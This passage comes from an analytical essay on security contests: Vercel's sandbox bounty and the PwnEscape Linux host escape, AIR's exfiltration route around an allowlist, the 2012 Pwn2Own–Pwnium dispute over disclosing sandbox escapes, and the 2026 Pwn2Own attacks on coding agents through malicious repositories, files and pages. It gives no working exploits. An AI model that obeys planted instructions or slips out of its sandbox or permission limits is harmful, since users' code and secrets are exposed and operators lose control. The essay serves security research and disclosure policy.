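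The confirmation on 3 October is the hardest step to defend. "We've confirmed a KVM 0day through our Vercel Sandbox bounty program," Rauch wrote, and promised a full account later. KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and cloud companies use it widely. Firerun praised Rauch for confirming the result promptly instead of concealing it. Yet for the next 12 days, anyone running virtual machines for strangers knew that a serious flaw existed but had no public information they could use to protect themselves. Attackers, meanwhile, had learned that looking for the flaw was worth their time.

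The announcement also named the wrong component, KVM. The flaw is in the host's networking code, according to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026). Operators or attackers who spent those 12 days examining KVM would have wasted their time. The headline of Blanco's *PwnEscape* (2026) still calls it a KVM flaw, although the article explains that KVM is not at fault.

Press coverage added a second confusion, which Vercel could have prevented with one more sentence on 3 October. Yibelo had announced a full escape from a virtual machine to root on the host, and Rauch had confirmed a zero-day. On 5 October, Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, combined these statements in a headline, reporting that Vercel had confirmed a complete escape. Firerun, writing the same day, was more careful and described the scope as Yibelo's claim plus Rauch's confirmation. The difference between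 the live memory leak and the takeover in the lab became clear only when detailed accounts appeared in mid-October.

A partial fix existed by 15 October. Tsirkin added a missing check at five places in the networking code and called the change "a defence in depth measure". The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and so did Red Hat. In their record, the maintainers describe the attack as local, meaning the attacker must already be running code inside a virtual machine. This is reassuring for most owners of Linux computers, but not for a company that rents sandboxes to anybody with an account or lets an AI agent run any code inside one.

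Most companies do not build their own kernels. They wait for the maintainers of a distribution, a packaged version of Linux, to adapt the fix to its kernel and test the result. Every kernel ever shipped by AlmaLinux, a distribution aimed at businesses, was vulnerable, including those in its three current versions, 8, 9 and 10. The day after pwn.ai's publication, AlmaLinux had patched kernels only in its testing repository, and its maintainers were asking users to help check them. Users who installed only finished releases, as is normal, were therefore still exposed when the flaw became public. After the release, each operator also had to install the new kernel on its hosts, which usually means moving or restarting every sandbox on them.

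In May, somebody leaked working attack code for another Linux kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, and it ran reliably on nearly all distributions, according to Ars Technica's *Linux bitten by second severe vulnerability in as many weeks* (2026). The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reports that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches by 8 May, around the day of the leak, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux were still preparing theirs. AlmaLinux users thus had a finished patch at least as early with an uncontrolled leak as with weeks of private coordination over PwnEscape. The two flaws needed different repairs, and one distribution is not a fair sample. Still, a long private period is of limited use to other operators if it ends before their suppliers have packages ready.

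The coordination did better at limiting what attackers received. In May they got a finished tool, but in October pwn.ai described the flaw and the memory leak while withholding the full details of how to take control of a host. The rest followed about three weeks later. On 8 November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported a demonstration in which code left a Firecracker microVM and ran as root on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* presented it as a blow to the idea of layered sandbox defences. Yibelo had already reported in October that he got the same result on his own machines, so the demonstration added proof and detail but did not reveal a new danger. By 8 November, Blanco had been reporting for more than two weeks on which distributions had a patch. Operators who still hadn't patched in November were worse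 off than before, but they had had time to act.

By 15 October, The Hacker News had found no report of a real attack using PwnEscape, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not listed the flaw in its catalogue of flaws under active attack. OpenNET's short notice in November mentions no attacks either. The lack of reports does not prove much about the earlier period, because a sandbox that reads its host's memory is harder to notice than one that crashes the host.

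### The leak that AIR published

On 12 October, three days before the account of PwnEscape appeared, the startup AIR published a way around Vercel's network boundary. The sandbox connects only to a server the customer has approved, and that server forwards the data to one the customer has not approved. Vercel's firewall does not block this because the connection it inspects is permitted. There was no fix, and Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, told Smalley that his team had contacted Vercel, which needed time because "it's unclear for them right now how it's going to be done".

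The August contest clearly covered sending data to an unauthorised destination, but there is no sign that AIR submitted its finding through the contest. Smalley describes direct contact between AIR and Vercel and does not mention the challenge, HackerOne or an award. She does not date their first contact, so it is unclear how much warning Vercel had. Vercel did not respond to her request for comment.

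Hoffman thought the weakness had been in the product for a long time, so it was probably there during the contest. Perhaps no entrant found it, or perhaps someone reported it and Vercel still had no fix six weeks after the contest closed. If no entrant found it, that would be a reason not to treat a contest as proof of security, even against the faults its rules explicitly name. If someone did report it, the contest would have succeeded in finding the flaw, and the delay would have been in fixing it. Vercel could settle the question by stating whether it had received the same finding before AIR came forward.

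AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the leak but could not rule it out. The potential harm is smaller than with PwnEscape, since the leak exposes only what is in the customer's own sandbox and gives no access to the host or to other customers. That may still be serious for a company whose agent handles private code or passwords. Hoffman compared the leak to a small version of the Hugging Face breach. He sells security for AI systems and has an interest in such comparisons, but he is right that an agent under hostile instructions could use a permitted connection to send data somewhere forbidden.

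Whether AIR should have waited to publish is debatable. By publishing, it gave attackers a method while Vercel's customers had no patch to install. It also gave those customers a reason to shorten their lists of approved sites or keep sensitive data out of the sandbox. Nic Adams of the security company 0rcus told Smalley that security has to account for what happens after the first connection. That also applies to other sandboxes with lists of approved sites, and their makers could start checking immediately.

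The two disclosures in the same week show that a contest host has little control over when findings are published. Yibelo had reported through Vercel's programme, and his full account came out once Linux had a fix, but AIR published before Vercel had one. Vercel had promised to make techniques found in the challenge permanent additions to the sandbox's defences, but it could make no such arrangement with people who never entered.

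### The firewall challenge of December 2025

Eight months earlier, Vercel had paid outsiders a similar sum to test its defenses against React2Shell, under easier conditions. React2Shell was a flaw in widely used web software that left sites running certain versions of Next.js open to attack. Vercel protected its customers with a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks, and then paid the outsiders to get harmful requests past it.

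Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that 116 researchers took part and that the company paid out more than $1 million, an average of at least $8,600 per researcher. Vercel updated its firewall 20 times within 48 hours as reports of new techniques came in, which puts the price of each update at more than $50,000. That is about the same as the reported award for PwnEscape, but the improvements are hardly comparable. A firewall update closed a gap in a filter against a known attack, while PwnEscape led to a repair in the operating system that much of the cloud industry uses.

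The December money was well spent because attackers were already at work. In the weeks after the flaw became public, the firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts, 2.3 million of them in a single day at the peak. Attackers might have found the same gaps as the paid researchers only hours later. Vercel also ran the firewall itself, so it could fix a gap without an outside maintainer's agreement and before anyone described the technique in public. Each update protected every site on its platform at once, without anyone installing anything.

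The December task also suited a crowd, because everybody knew the attack and the question was how many ways it could be disguised. Many people trying different tricks will find those ways faster than a few specialists. Breaking a microVM takes rarer skills and more patience, so one good team may matter more than a hundred entrants. A developer who wants to copy Vercel should expect the cheap, fast improvements of December only where it controls the defence and can change it within hours. If the target depends on other people's software, the developer should expect results closer to August's.

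### What other providers gained and risked

Vercel noted in its findings that nearly every large cloud uses the same layer of Linux to keep its customers apart. AlmaLinux said that public and private clouds, companies that rent out virtual machines, and platforms that run untrusted code had the most reason to take notice. AI developers that run agents in virtual machines on Linux hosts have the same reason. Vercel paid for a fix that all of them received. This is a strong argument for the contest, but also a reason to expect too few contests, since a provider can wait for a competitor to fund the next one.

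But the disclosure put operators at risk if they had not yet patched the flaw. How much that risk counts against the contest depends mostly on how soon someone else would have found the flaw. Its age suggests that it was well hidden, and if it would have stayed hidden for another decade, the contest created a danger that had not existed in practice. However, pwn.ai found it with the help of a model that other people can use, and researchers have been finding similar weaknesses elsewhere. In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported a separate flaw that let researchers read 127 gigabytes of memory from a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean. That flaw was in KVM itself and affected machines with AMD processors on which customers can run one virtual machine inside another.

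These other discoveries make it likely that people would have kept attacking the barrier between virtual machines and their hosts without the contest, though they don't prove that anyone else was close to finding PwnEscape. On balance, the contest probably reduced the danger to other providers, because it led someone to find the flaw and report it, and no attack is known to have followed. It would have reduced the danger more if patched kernels had been ready for ordinary users by 15 October. Security teams were already struggling to keep up with updates, and every contest of this kind adds to their work. In May, The Record reported a warning from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI tools were about to cause a surge of urgent software updates.

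A private team with the same model and skills could also have found PwnEscape and reported the flaw confidentially to the kernel's maintainers, and the fix would still have reached everyone. The open call attracted pwn.ai without Vercel having to know in advance whom to hire, and it included a commitment to publish that Vercel could not quietly drop. It exposed Vercel to little new risk, because anyone could already rent a sandbox and attack it from the inside. An open call to attack an AI developer's internal test network would add more risk, because outsiders do not already have that access.

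The most avoidable risk came from the order of the announcements. A contest host can expect some of the best findings to be in other people's software, so it can arrange beforehand how to involve the maintainers and the main distributions, and say nothing in public until the distributions have packages ready. With Linux, this secrecy can last only until the fix enters the main version, because the source code is open and everyone can then see the change. Silvanovich's warning that language models can turn a published fix into an attack almost immediately applies here. The distributions therefore need to prepare and test their packages before the fix becomes visible, and a host would do better to use its weeks of silence for that than for preparing its own announcement.

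## Pwn2Own and Pwnium in 2012: must a winner hand over the escape?

Vercel promised to publish the techniques that won its contest, which assumes that winners reveal them. In 2012 the organisers of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, let winners keep secret the most valuable part of an attack on Google's Chrome browser. Google objected, withdrew its sponsorship shortly before the event and set up a rival contest at the same conference, Pwnium, which required winners to disclose the whole attack. For three days in March, hackers could attack Chrome under either rule.

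### How Pwn2Own began and how it works

Pwn2Own started in 2007 at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. ("Pwn" is slang for taking control of a computer.) The conference's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, called it "a quantitative experiment on the real security of OSX", Apple's operating system (Mahoney, 2007, *PWN to OWN*). The announcement (reproduced in Gruber, 2007) offered two MacBook Pros with current security updates and otherwise default settings. Attendees could connect to them over a network, and the first to break into one could take it home. The laptops attracted less interest than Ruiu had expected. The winner received $10,000 as well as a MacBook (Gorenc, 2022, *Pwn2Own Vancouver Returns for the 15th Anniversary of the Contest*). Ruiu said afterwards that "it took a cash prize to bring the flaw out of the woodwork" (*mac gets whacked*, 2007). Dino Dai Zovi, who found the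 flaw, said he had a day job in finance and mainly hoped to prove something concrete about Mac security.

By 2012 Pwn2Own was run by the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), part of TippingPoint, an HP division that sold network security equipment. Entrants prepare their attacks beforehand and try them at a scheduled time on a fully updated product. An attempt may last 30 seconds, but the preparation often takes hundreds of hours, according to *Pwn2Own*, a post for the ZDI by Childs (2017). If the attack works, the entrant gives the ZDI the details of the flaw in return for the prize, and the ZDI tells the product's maker. TippingPoint can also use the details to build protection into its own products, as SC Media's *Hacking contest bifurcates in Vancouver spat* explains. Unlike Vercel, which ran its own contest, a maker at Pwn2Own learns only what the organizer's rules require the winner to reveal.

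### The dispute

Chrome processes web pages inside a sandbox, so a complete attack needs at least two flaws, one to run the attacker's code inside it and another to escape. The second flaw may be in Chrome, Windows or a plug-in such as Adobe's Flash Player.

In 2011 Google offered $20,000 at Pwn2Own for a successful attack on Chrome, and nobody claimed it. Google pledged the same amount for 2012, according to Kerner's *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?* (2012). Earlier winners had given software makers the full exploit (the working attack), but Google then discovered that the new rules did not require winners to hand it over, or even to reveal all the flaws behind it. Google's *Pwnium* (2012), published on 27 February, called the change "worrisome" and announced the company's own contest.

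Aaron Portnoy of TippingPoint told Kerner that makers "always receive full details for vulnerabilities discovered during the Pwn2Own contest". The two companies' statements seem to conflict, probably because they were talking about different things. TechCentral.ie's *Chrome succumbs to Pwn2Own contest hack* reports that entrants had to disclose the flaw that let them run code, but not the sandbox escape. The ZDI could therefore pass on everything it received, and Google still might not get the escape.

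The ZDI defended the exemption by arguing that sandbox escapes were rare and that a finder could sell one for more than any prize on offer. A reader comment under Tom's Guide's *Pwn2Own Host Responds to Google's Departure* quotes the ZDI as believing that "there would be no competitors targeting Chrome" if the rules required winners to hand over the escape. Google would then learn nothing, whereas under the exemption it would at least learn about the first flaw.

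Market prices supported the ZDI's position. *Shopping For Zero-Days* (Greenberg, 2012) listed prices gathered from people in the trade, which the digital-rights group EFF summarised as well over $100,000 for an attack on a popular browser. These prices assumed an exclusive sale and that nobody told the software's maker about the flaw. Some buyers paid in instalments that depended on the flaw staying unpatched. Reporting an escape to Google would destroy most of its resale value, so a prize that required this had to compete with the full market price.

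Google argued that if the maker repairs only the first flaw, whoever holds the escape can combine it with the next such flaw and attack users again. Google also wanted complete exploits so that its engineers could study the techniques and improve the sandbox and their automated tests, as well as fix the individual flaws. The company was flattered that nobody had broken Chrome in earlier years, but the lack of successful attacks had made it harder to learn.

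Pwnium offered up to $1 million, at three rates:

- $60,000 for an attack that used only flaws in Chrome
- $40,000 for one that combined a flaw in Chrome with flaws elsewhere, for example in Windows
- $20,000 for one that used no flaw in Chrome, such as an attack through Flash

Every Pwnium attack had to work reliably from start to finish against the latest version of Chrome, using flaws that were unknown to Google and that the entrant had not shared with anyone else. Entrants had to submit their work to Google before anyone else, and Google promised to send flaws in other products to their makers immediately. Google would pay each qualifying entry in full until the money ran out. Pwn2Own ranked entrants by points and paid the top three $60,000, $30,000 and $15,000.

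The ZDI wrote that "it is incredibly unlikely that anyone will participate" in Google's contest for $60,000.

### What the two contests produced

On 7 March a team from VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits to governments, broke Chrome at Pwn2Own about five minutes after the start. According to 9to5Google, VUPEN's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said the team spent about six weeks on the work and used two flaws, one to defeat Windows' memory protections and one to escape Chrome's sandbox. TechSpot's *Google Chrome breached at Pwn2Own and Pwnium* reported that VUPEN was willing to hand over the memory-protection exploit but kept the sandbox escape for its customers. "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million," Bekrar told Greenberg (2012) in *Meet The Hackers Who Sell Spies The Tools To Crack Your PC*. VUPEN still won the contest and its $60,000 first prize.

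The flaw VUPEN did reveal was worth little. *Pwnium* (Evans and McCoy, 2012), written for Google, reported that it was in Flash, and the ZDI passed it to Adobe. Chris Evans of Google's Chrome security team wrote on his own blog, in *$60k is more than enough to encourage disclosure of full exploits* (2012), that Adobe had already fixed it in the next version of Flash. VUPEN had given up "a doomed asset" and gained $60,000 and a great deal of publicity. Evans had helped to run the rival contest and was hardly neutral, but his claim about the pending fix was specific enough for others to check.

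Vulners' *CVE-2012-1846*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the withheld escape under Chrome but notes that the affected product might turn out to be a different one, because VUPEN had not identified it. The uncertainty mattered a good deal to anyone hoping to fix the flaw, since they did not know which company should be looking for it, though VUPEN reportedly said that "it really doesn't matter if it's third-party code".

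Google had two winners. Sergey Glazunov, a Russian university student, qualified for $60,000 on the first day. He was already the most productive outside finder of Chrome flaws and had earned nearly $59,000 from Google's ordinary bounty in 2011, TechCentral.ie reported. The other winner, a 17-year-old, used the name Pinkie Pie because his employer had not approved his taking part. He needed a week and a half for his attack, according to Help Net Security's *Teen exploits three 0-days to hack Chrome, earns $60K from Google*, which counted three flaws in it. Google's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) later counted six.

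In both cases Google sent users a fix within 24 hours of receiving the report. It also added defences based on the complete exploits. Google didn't publish its analysis of Pinkie Pie's attack until 22 May, which gave Chrome's automatic updates more than two months to reach users. Unlike Vercel with PwnEscape, Google controlled both the fix and its delivery.

The ZDI had been wrong that nobody would enter for $60,000, but right that VUPEN would not. A commenter on Evans's blog objected that the winners were a student and someone from a poor country, and that nobody with a proper job in security had entered. Evans replied that working researchers had told him they might have managed a $40,000 or $60,000 attack if the logistics had suited them. Two entries are too few to settle who was right, but they show that some capable people will report an escape for less than a government might pay, perhaps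 because they would never have sold it to one. Requiring disclosure excludes firms like VUPEN, but the maker lost little by that in 2012, since VUPEN had kept its escape anyway.

Evans also criticised the ranked prizes. Willem Pinckaers and Vincenzo Iozzo had entered Pwn2Own at the last minute with an attack on Firefox and won the $30,000 second prize. Evans suspected they had waited to see whether a prize was still available, and might otherwise have kept the flaw to themselves. He recommended a fixed reward for each exploit and no payment for flaws the maker had already fixed in a development version.

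### The ZDI changes its rule

The ZDI adopted Google's position for 2013. Infosecurity Magazine's *HP's Pwn2Own hacking contest targets browsers, plug-ins* reports that entrants had to escape a product's sandbox, if it had one, then hand over a working exploit and details of every flaw they had used. *Show off Your Security Skills* (Evans, 2013) announced that Google had worked with the ZDI on the rules and was returning as a sponsor. The prize pool rose from $105,000 to $560,000, including $100,000 for Chrome.

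Bekrar said that under such a rule VUPEN would "probably not enter or we have to use some tricks" (Lemos, 2013, *Pwn2Own Hacking Contest Bounties Exceed $500,000*). VUPEN entered anyway and won $100,000 for Internet Explorer, $70,000 for Flash and $60,000 for Firefox (Lemos, 2013, *Java, Adobe Plug-Ins, Browsers All Fail to Survive Pwn2Own Contest*).

Two researchers from MWR Labs, known as Nils and Jon, won the Chrome prize with one flaw in Chrome and another in the Windows kernel. Google fixed the Chrome flaw within 24 hours. Evans (2013) noted with satisfaction in *Pwnium 3 and Pwn2Own Results* that the new rules required the pair to give the Windows flaw to Microsoft. A year earlier, entrants with a similar attack could have kept the flaw that broke the sandbox to themselves.

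The 2013 contest attracted plenty of entrants despite compulsory disclosure. But the prizes had also risen, which may have offset any deterrent effect of the rule. VUPEN had refused to share one escape for $60,000, and a year later it handed over several complete attacks for $230,000. It may have found the new prices acceptable, or brought only the flaws it could most easily spare.

The Zero Day Initiative has since priced the parts of an attack separately. Under its current browser rules, it pays $75,000 for taking over Chrome's page-handling process and $175,000 for an attack that also escapes the sandbox. Someone who has no escape, or won't reveal one, can still report the first part for the smaller prize.

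### Why Google gave up the yearly contest

Google's *Announcing Pwnium 2* (2012) offered up to $2 million in prizes for the second contest, held in October 2012 at a conference in Kuala Lumpur. Google (2012) confirmed the next day that Pinkie Pie had won $60,000 with another attack that relied only on flaws in Chrome. The third contest, in March 2013, moved to Chrome OS, Google's operating system for laptops, and offered $110,000 or $150,000 per attack from a pool of $3.14159 million. Nobody won, but Google paid Pinkie Pie $40,000 for an incomplete attack. Google had advertised more than $6 million across the three contests and paid $220,000, so the size of a pool is a poor guide to what a contest will cost its host.

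Evans thanked Pinkie Pie for submitting what he had at the deadline instead of holding on to his flaws until he could complete the attack. A commenter on Evans's blog had pointed out in March 2012 that others had a financial reason to wait. By the commenter's account, Google's ordinary bounty then paid $3,133.70 for a sandbox escape. The commenter wrote that nobody sane would accept that when they could wait a year for $60,000, and that users would be unprotected in the meantime. On money alone, waiting was the better choice if the flaw had more than about a one-in-twenty chance of surviving until the next contest. With a standing reward of $50,000, that chance would have to be more than five in six.

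In February 2015 Google replaced the yearly contest with a permanent offer of up to $50,000 for comparable attacks on Chrome OS. Willis (2015), in *Pwnium V*, explained that anyone who found such an attack was "highly likely" to save it for the contest. Google could not fix the flaws in the meantime, and the finder risked a collision, in which somebody else reports the same flaw first. The yearly event also shut people out, because they had to finish an attack by March, register in advance, travel to the conference and get a good time slot. Google asked its handful of past participants if they wanted to report all year, and they said yes.

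Willis gave no figures on how many flaws people had held back, so his argument rests on their incentive to do so. The permanent offer was a third of the top prize in 2013, which made the change cheaper for Google as well as safer for users. Pwn2Own remained a yearly contest, so its entrants could still save up browser flaws for it.

Childs defends the yearly event by arguing that attacks shown there lead other researchers to look for similar flaws and makers to build new defences. One flaw was enough to win at the first Pwn2Own, but a winning attack on Chrome in 2016 needed four, in products from three companies. The makers' work outside the contest must account for some of that progress. Google later extended its standing rewards to escapes from Linux and virtual machines. Pwn2Own has continued, and its targets in 2026 included coding agents.

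In an agent containment contest, entrants start inside the sandbox, so the host is paying only for the escape. If winners could keep the escape secret, the host would learn that a flaw exists but not where it is. The terms should therefore require winners to hand over the working exploit and every flaw it uses before they are paid. They should also commit the host to reporting flaws in outside software, such as the Linux flaw behind PwnEscape, to that software's maintainers. A fixed price for each escape is better than a ranking because it gives entrants a reason to report an escape even after someone else has won. Smaller payments for incomplete attacks would encourage people to report flaws they might otherwise save. If the host plans to repeat the contest, it also needs a standing bounty that pays nearly as much, or anyone who finds an escape between contests will have a reason to withhold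 it until the next one.

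## Pwn2Own Berlin 2026: coding agents as targets

Pwn2Own added a category for coding agents at its Berlin contest on 14 to 16 May 2026. Entrants broke all three agents on the list: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Ten of the eleven attempts worked, but five of them relied at least partly on flaws that were already known. The contest attracted more entries than it could stage, and some of the people it turned away took their findings elsewhere.

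The ZDI, which still runs Pwn2Own, now belongs to the security company Trend Micro and carries its TrendAI brand. Over the three days it paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. A year earlier it had paid $1,078,750 for 28. Some reports call 2026 the first year for AI targets, but Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, was already announcing "our first ever AI attempts". As Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, explained, the organisers then split the single AI category into four:

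- coding agents
- AI databases, which store the material that AI applications search
- local inference, meaning software for running models on one's own computers or passing requests to them
- Nvidia's AI software

Entrants attacked ten of the thirteen AI targets and broke nine. The exception was an Oracle database, which faced one attempt that ran out of time. The posted prizes come to $205,000 for coding agents, $153,750 for local inference, $117,500 for Nvidia software and $20,000 for databases. Together that is about 38% of the contest's payout. (The posted prizes for the whole contest add up to $10,000 less than the announced total, so one of the last day's figures is probably wrong.)

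### What counted as a win

The Zero Day Initiative's rules required an attack on a coding agent to begin with something the attacker controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, that the agent encountered during ordinary work. The attack then had to run code chosen by the entrant and act outside the agent's "intended sandbox and permissions boundaries". Flaws in a tool the agent relied on also counted if the organisers accepted at registration that the tool was native to the product.

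The agents ran on Windows 11 or macOS with their default settings. The rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary, attacks that needed the user to switch off permission prompts, flaws in third-party add-ons, and the use of features working as intended. An entrant who only talked Claude Code into doing something foolish, as the phishing exercise at Anthropic did, would probably not have won a prize.

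The contest's general rules require a full sandbox escape if the target has a sandbox, unless a category provides otherwise. The coding agent category makes no exception, but it leaves each product's sandbox at its default setting. Entrants therefore had to escape any sandbox that was on by default. If a product's sandbox was off by default, bypassing the permission prompts was presumably enough. The posted results don't show which barrier each attack crossed, so the ten successes may not all have been sandbox escapes.

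Each entrant had three ten-minute attempts. The top prize was $40,000 for Claude Code or Codex and $30,000 for Cursor. A random draw set the order. An entrant who broke an agent after someone else had won the full prize received half. The organisers could also reduce the prize if a flaw was already known.

### The eleven attempts

The table combines the results that Childs posted each day.

| Day | Agent | Entrant | Outcome | Prize | Was the flaw already known? |
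|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Codex | Le Duc Anh Vu, Viettel Cyber Security | Ran out of time | None | Not applicable |
| 14 May | Codex | Compass Security | Worked | $40,000 | No |
| 14 May | Codex | maitai, Doyensec | Worked | $10,000 | Yes, to OpenAI |
| 14 May | Claude Code | Nguyen Thanh Dat, Viettel Cyber Security | Worked | $20,000 | Yes, to Anthropic |
| 15 May | Cursor | Le Duc Anh Vu, Viettel Cyber Security | Worked | $30,000 | No |
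| 15 May | Claude Code or Claude Desktop | Sina Kheirkhah, Summoning Team | Worked | $10,000 | Yes, but to whom is not stated |
| 15 May | Codex | Sina Kheirkhah, Summoning Team | Worked | $20,000 | No |
| 15 May | Cursor | Compass Security | Worked | $15,000 | No |
| 16 May | Codex | Satoki Tsuji, Ikotas Labs | Worked | $20,000 | No |
| 16 May | Claude Code | Compass Security | Worked | $20,000 | At least partly, from an earlier attempt |
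| 16 May | Claude Code | Byung Young Yi, Out Of Bounds | Worked | $20,000 | Yes, previously disclosed |

The sources disagree about two entries. Childs's pre-contest schedule lists Kheirkhah's first target as Claude Code, but Childs's results list it as Claude Desktop. TrendAI's later commentary credits the second Cursor win to STARLabs, but the schedule and the results both name Compass Security, and STARLabs' three other prizes add up to its announced winnings of $242,500.

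The high success rate is weak evidence that coding agents are easy to break, because people generally enter Pwn2Own only once they have an attack that works in their own tests. The one failed attempt is also little evidence that Codex is secure, since three other teams broke it using new flaws.

Two attacks, one on Codex and one on Claude Code, used flaws the maker already knew about, and they still worked on the version users had. The delay was in repairing the flaws, and a prize for finding them again could do little to speed that up. The results don't include how long either company had known. Anthropic may have had only a day or two's notice of some other flaws, since TrendAI reports that two of the attacks on Claude Code used flaws shown earlier in the same contest.

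About $80,000 of the $205,000 went to attacks that overlapped with known flaws. Vercel's rule against paying for duplicates would have saved most of that. But duplicates have some value as evidence, because if several teams prepare for months and find the same flaw, an attacker could plausibly find it too, which gives the maker a reason to fix it quickly. Entrants also cannot know what others have reported, and might not travel to Berlin if someone else's earlier report could leave them with no prize.

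### Powerful tools and misplaced trust

TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the problems in all three agents to two causes. First, agents rely on common developer tools that have gained many capabilities over the years, some of which become liabilities when an agent uses the tools on a stranger's files. Second, agents ask users to accept risks that they may be unable to judge. Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly all permission requests is consistent with the second cause.

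The details published so far fit this explanation. Two of the three new Codex flaws were in how Codex handled configuration files, and the third was in how it passed instructions to another developer tool. Each attack required the victim to open a malicious folder or file, or visit a malicious page. This is a small obstacle, because programmers often open other people's folders.

In a longer report, TrendAI calls this the "trust boundary problem" and says that every AI product that was successfully attacked in Berlin accepted whatever arrived through an outside tool or protocol without checking it. That is too sweeping, because the winning attack on Chroma, one of the databases, combined an arithmetic error with a timing error, both old kinds of programming mistake. TrendAI's staff also attended only some of the private sessions in which winners explained their attacks, and the company sells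 products to monitor AI agents.

The same report describes the attacks on Codex as ending in "root-level code execution", meaning full administrative control. The ZDI's advisories describe only code running with the current user's rights. The advisories are probably more reliable, since each covers a single flaw. The difference may be small for a programmer, because the user's rights already give access to the source code and often to the passwords stored beside it.

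Language models helped with much of this work. TrendAI's headline claim is that every team used one, but the text bases this on the sessions its writer attended, and the longer report mentions a small number of teams that worked entirely without AI. The two statements may refer to different things. Nearly everyone in the attended sessions had used a model to write the compulsory technical paper, and some had used one to translate it, but neither use means that a model found the flaw. Many teams did use coding agents to look for flaws, and complained of many false leads. Others used models mainly to build the attack or to hide it from security software. No one in those sessions reported using Anthropic's Mythos. The writer, who had tried such tools, suspected that the software directing a model may matter more than the model itself.

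### The sandboxes that nobody attacked

Pwn2Own Berlin also offered prizes for breaking the kind of barrier that Vercel would test in August. Amazon's co-sponsorship let the organisers raise the reward for Firecracker to $100,000. The reward was $60,000 each for Docker Engine and containerd, two widely used programs for running containers, and $50,000 for KVM. The schedule lists no attempts on any of these four targets.

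Three months later, Vercel's top award of $50,000 was enough to attract the team that found PwnEscape. The difference in rules may partly explain this. A win against Firecracker in Berlin required running code on the host, so the memory leak that Yibelo demonstrated on Vercel's live service would have earned nothing there by itself. The rules also required the first flaw in an attack to be in the registered target. PwnEscape is in the networking code of the host's kernel, which the organisers might have ruled was not part of Firecracker. A developer who wants to know whether a sandbox can be escaped should pay for any route out of it, whichever component contains the flaw.

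The lack of scheduled attempts on Firecracker is poor evidence that it was secure in May, because the organisers were turning entries away and have not published a list of what they refused. Entrants broke other isolation software. A researcher from STARLabs escaped from a virtual machine on VMware ESXi, took over the host and then ran code in a second virtual machine, earning $200,000. Two entrants escaped from containers through Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to Nvidia's chips, and earned $50,000 and $25,000. These results matter to any AI developer that uses the same software in public products or private tests.

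The contest could not show whether the environments in which developers test unreleased models were secure. It tested finished products on a single computer, with a user present and the default protections on, conditions very unlike those of OpenAI's research network. Artifactory, the package server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet that month, was not among Berlin's 31 targets. Even if it had been, a successful attack on a fresh copy would not have revealed how OpenAI had connected its own, or whether anyone there would act on an alert. Each contest attempt lasts ten minutes, and nobody is trying to detect it.

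### Entrants turned away

TrendAI confirms that Pwn2Own reached capacity for the first time and closed registration before the planned deadline. Close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). The final schedule had room for 49 attempts over three days, and for each attempt staff had to prepare the equipment, watch the attack and check the explanation afterwards. Childs told the site that the organisers had expected the AI targets to be popular but "were clearly incorrect about the rate of late entries". He attributed the increase to researchers using AI to find flaws and write the registration documents.

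By one count, more than 150 researchers were rejected, but Security Point Break could not verify that number. Five of the 49 scheduled entrants then withdrew, so about a tenth of the places went unused even though people with working attacks had been turned away.

Reports differ on what the rejected researchers did next. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) described dozens of them "releasing their secrets for free" in a wave of revenge. Its main example is a group called xchglabs, which had reportedly prepared 86 flaws in products including Docker, PyTorch and Nvidia's software. Hackread says the group sent these to the products' makers and also posted details online, while Security Point Break mentions only the reports to the makers. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) cites a report on social media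 that some researchers went to the makers and others had begun to publish attacks.

The best-documented case is less serious than the headlines suggested. A researcher known as ggwhyp had a complete attack on the Firefox browser, failed to get a place in the contest and reported the flaws to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla told Security Point Break that it had fixed them in an update released the week of the contest. It knew of no attacks on users and believed that nobody had published the attack code, although demonstration videos were circulating. Some rejected entrants may well have released usable attacks before a fix existed, but the evidence is second-hand.

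Childs confirmed that Mozilla's fix also broke other Firefox entries that the contest had already accepted. Of the three entrants scheduled to attack Firefox, two withdrew and the third could not get the attack to work, though the organisers have not linked each of those outcomes to the update. Firefox users benefited because they received the fix before the contest rather than after it, but the entrants whose attacks it broke lost weeks of work.

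The episode also supports Google's 2015 complaint that a yearly contest encourages people to save up flaws. If the figure of 86 is right, a single group was holding a large stock of unfixed flaws in the hope of a place on stage. Turning the group away revealed that stock but did not create it. Rejection does add a danger, because a disappointed entrant may publish an attack out of anger or sell it. A contest with a fixed number of places should therefore offer everyone it rejects an immediate, paid alternative. Childs did direct rejected entrants to the makers or to the ZDI's regular programme, but by then many had planned around a stage prize and its publicity.

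### Repairs and new entry rules

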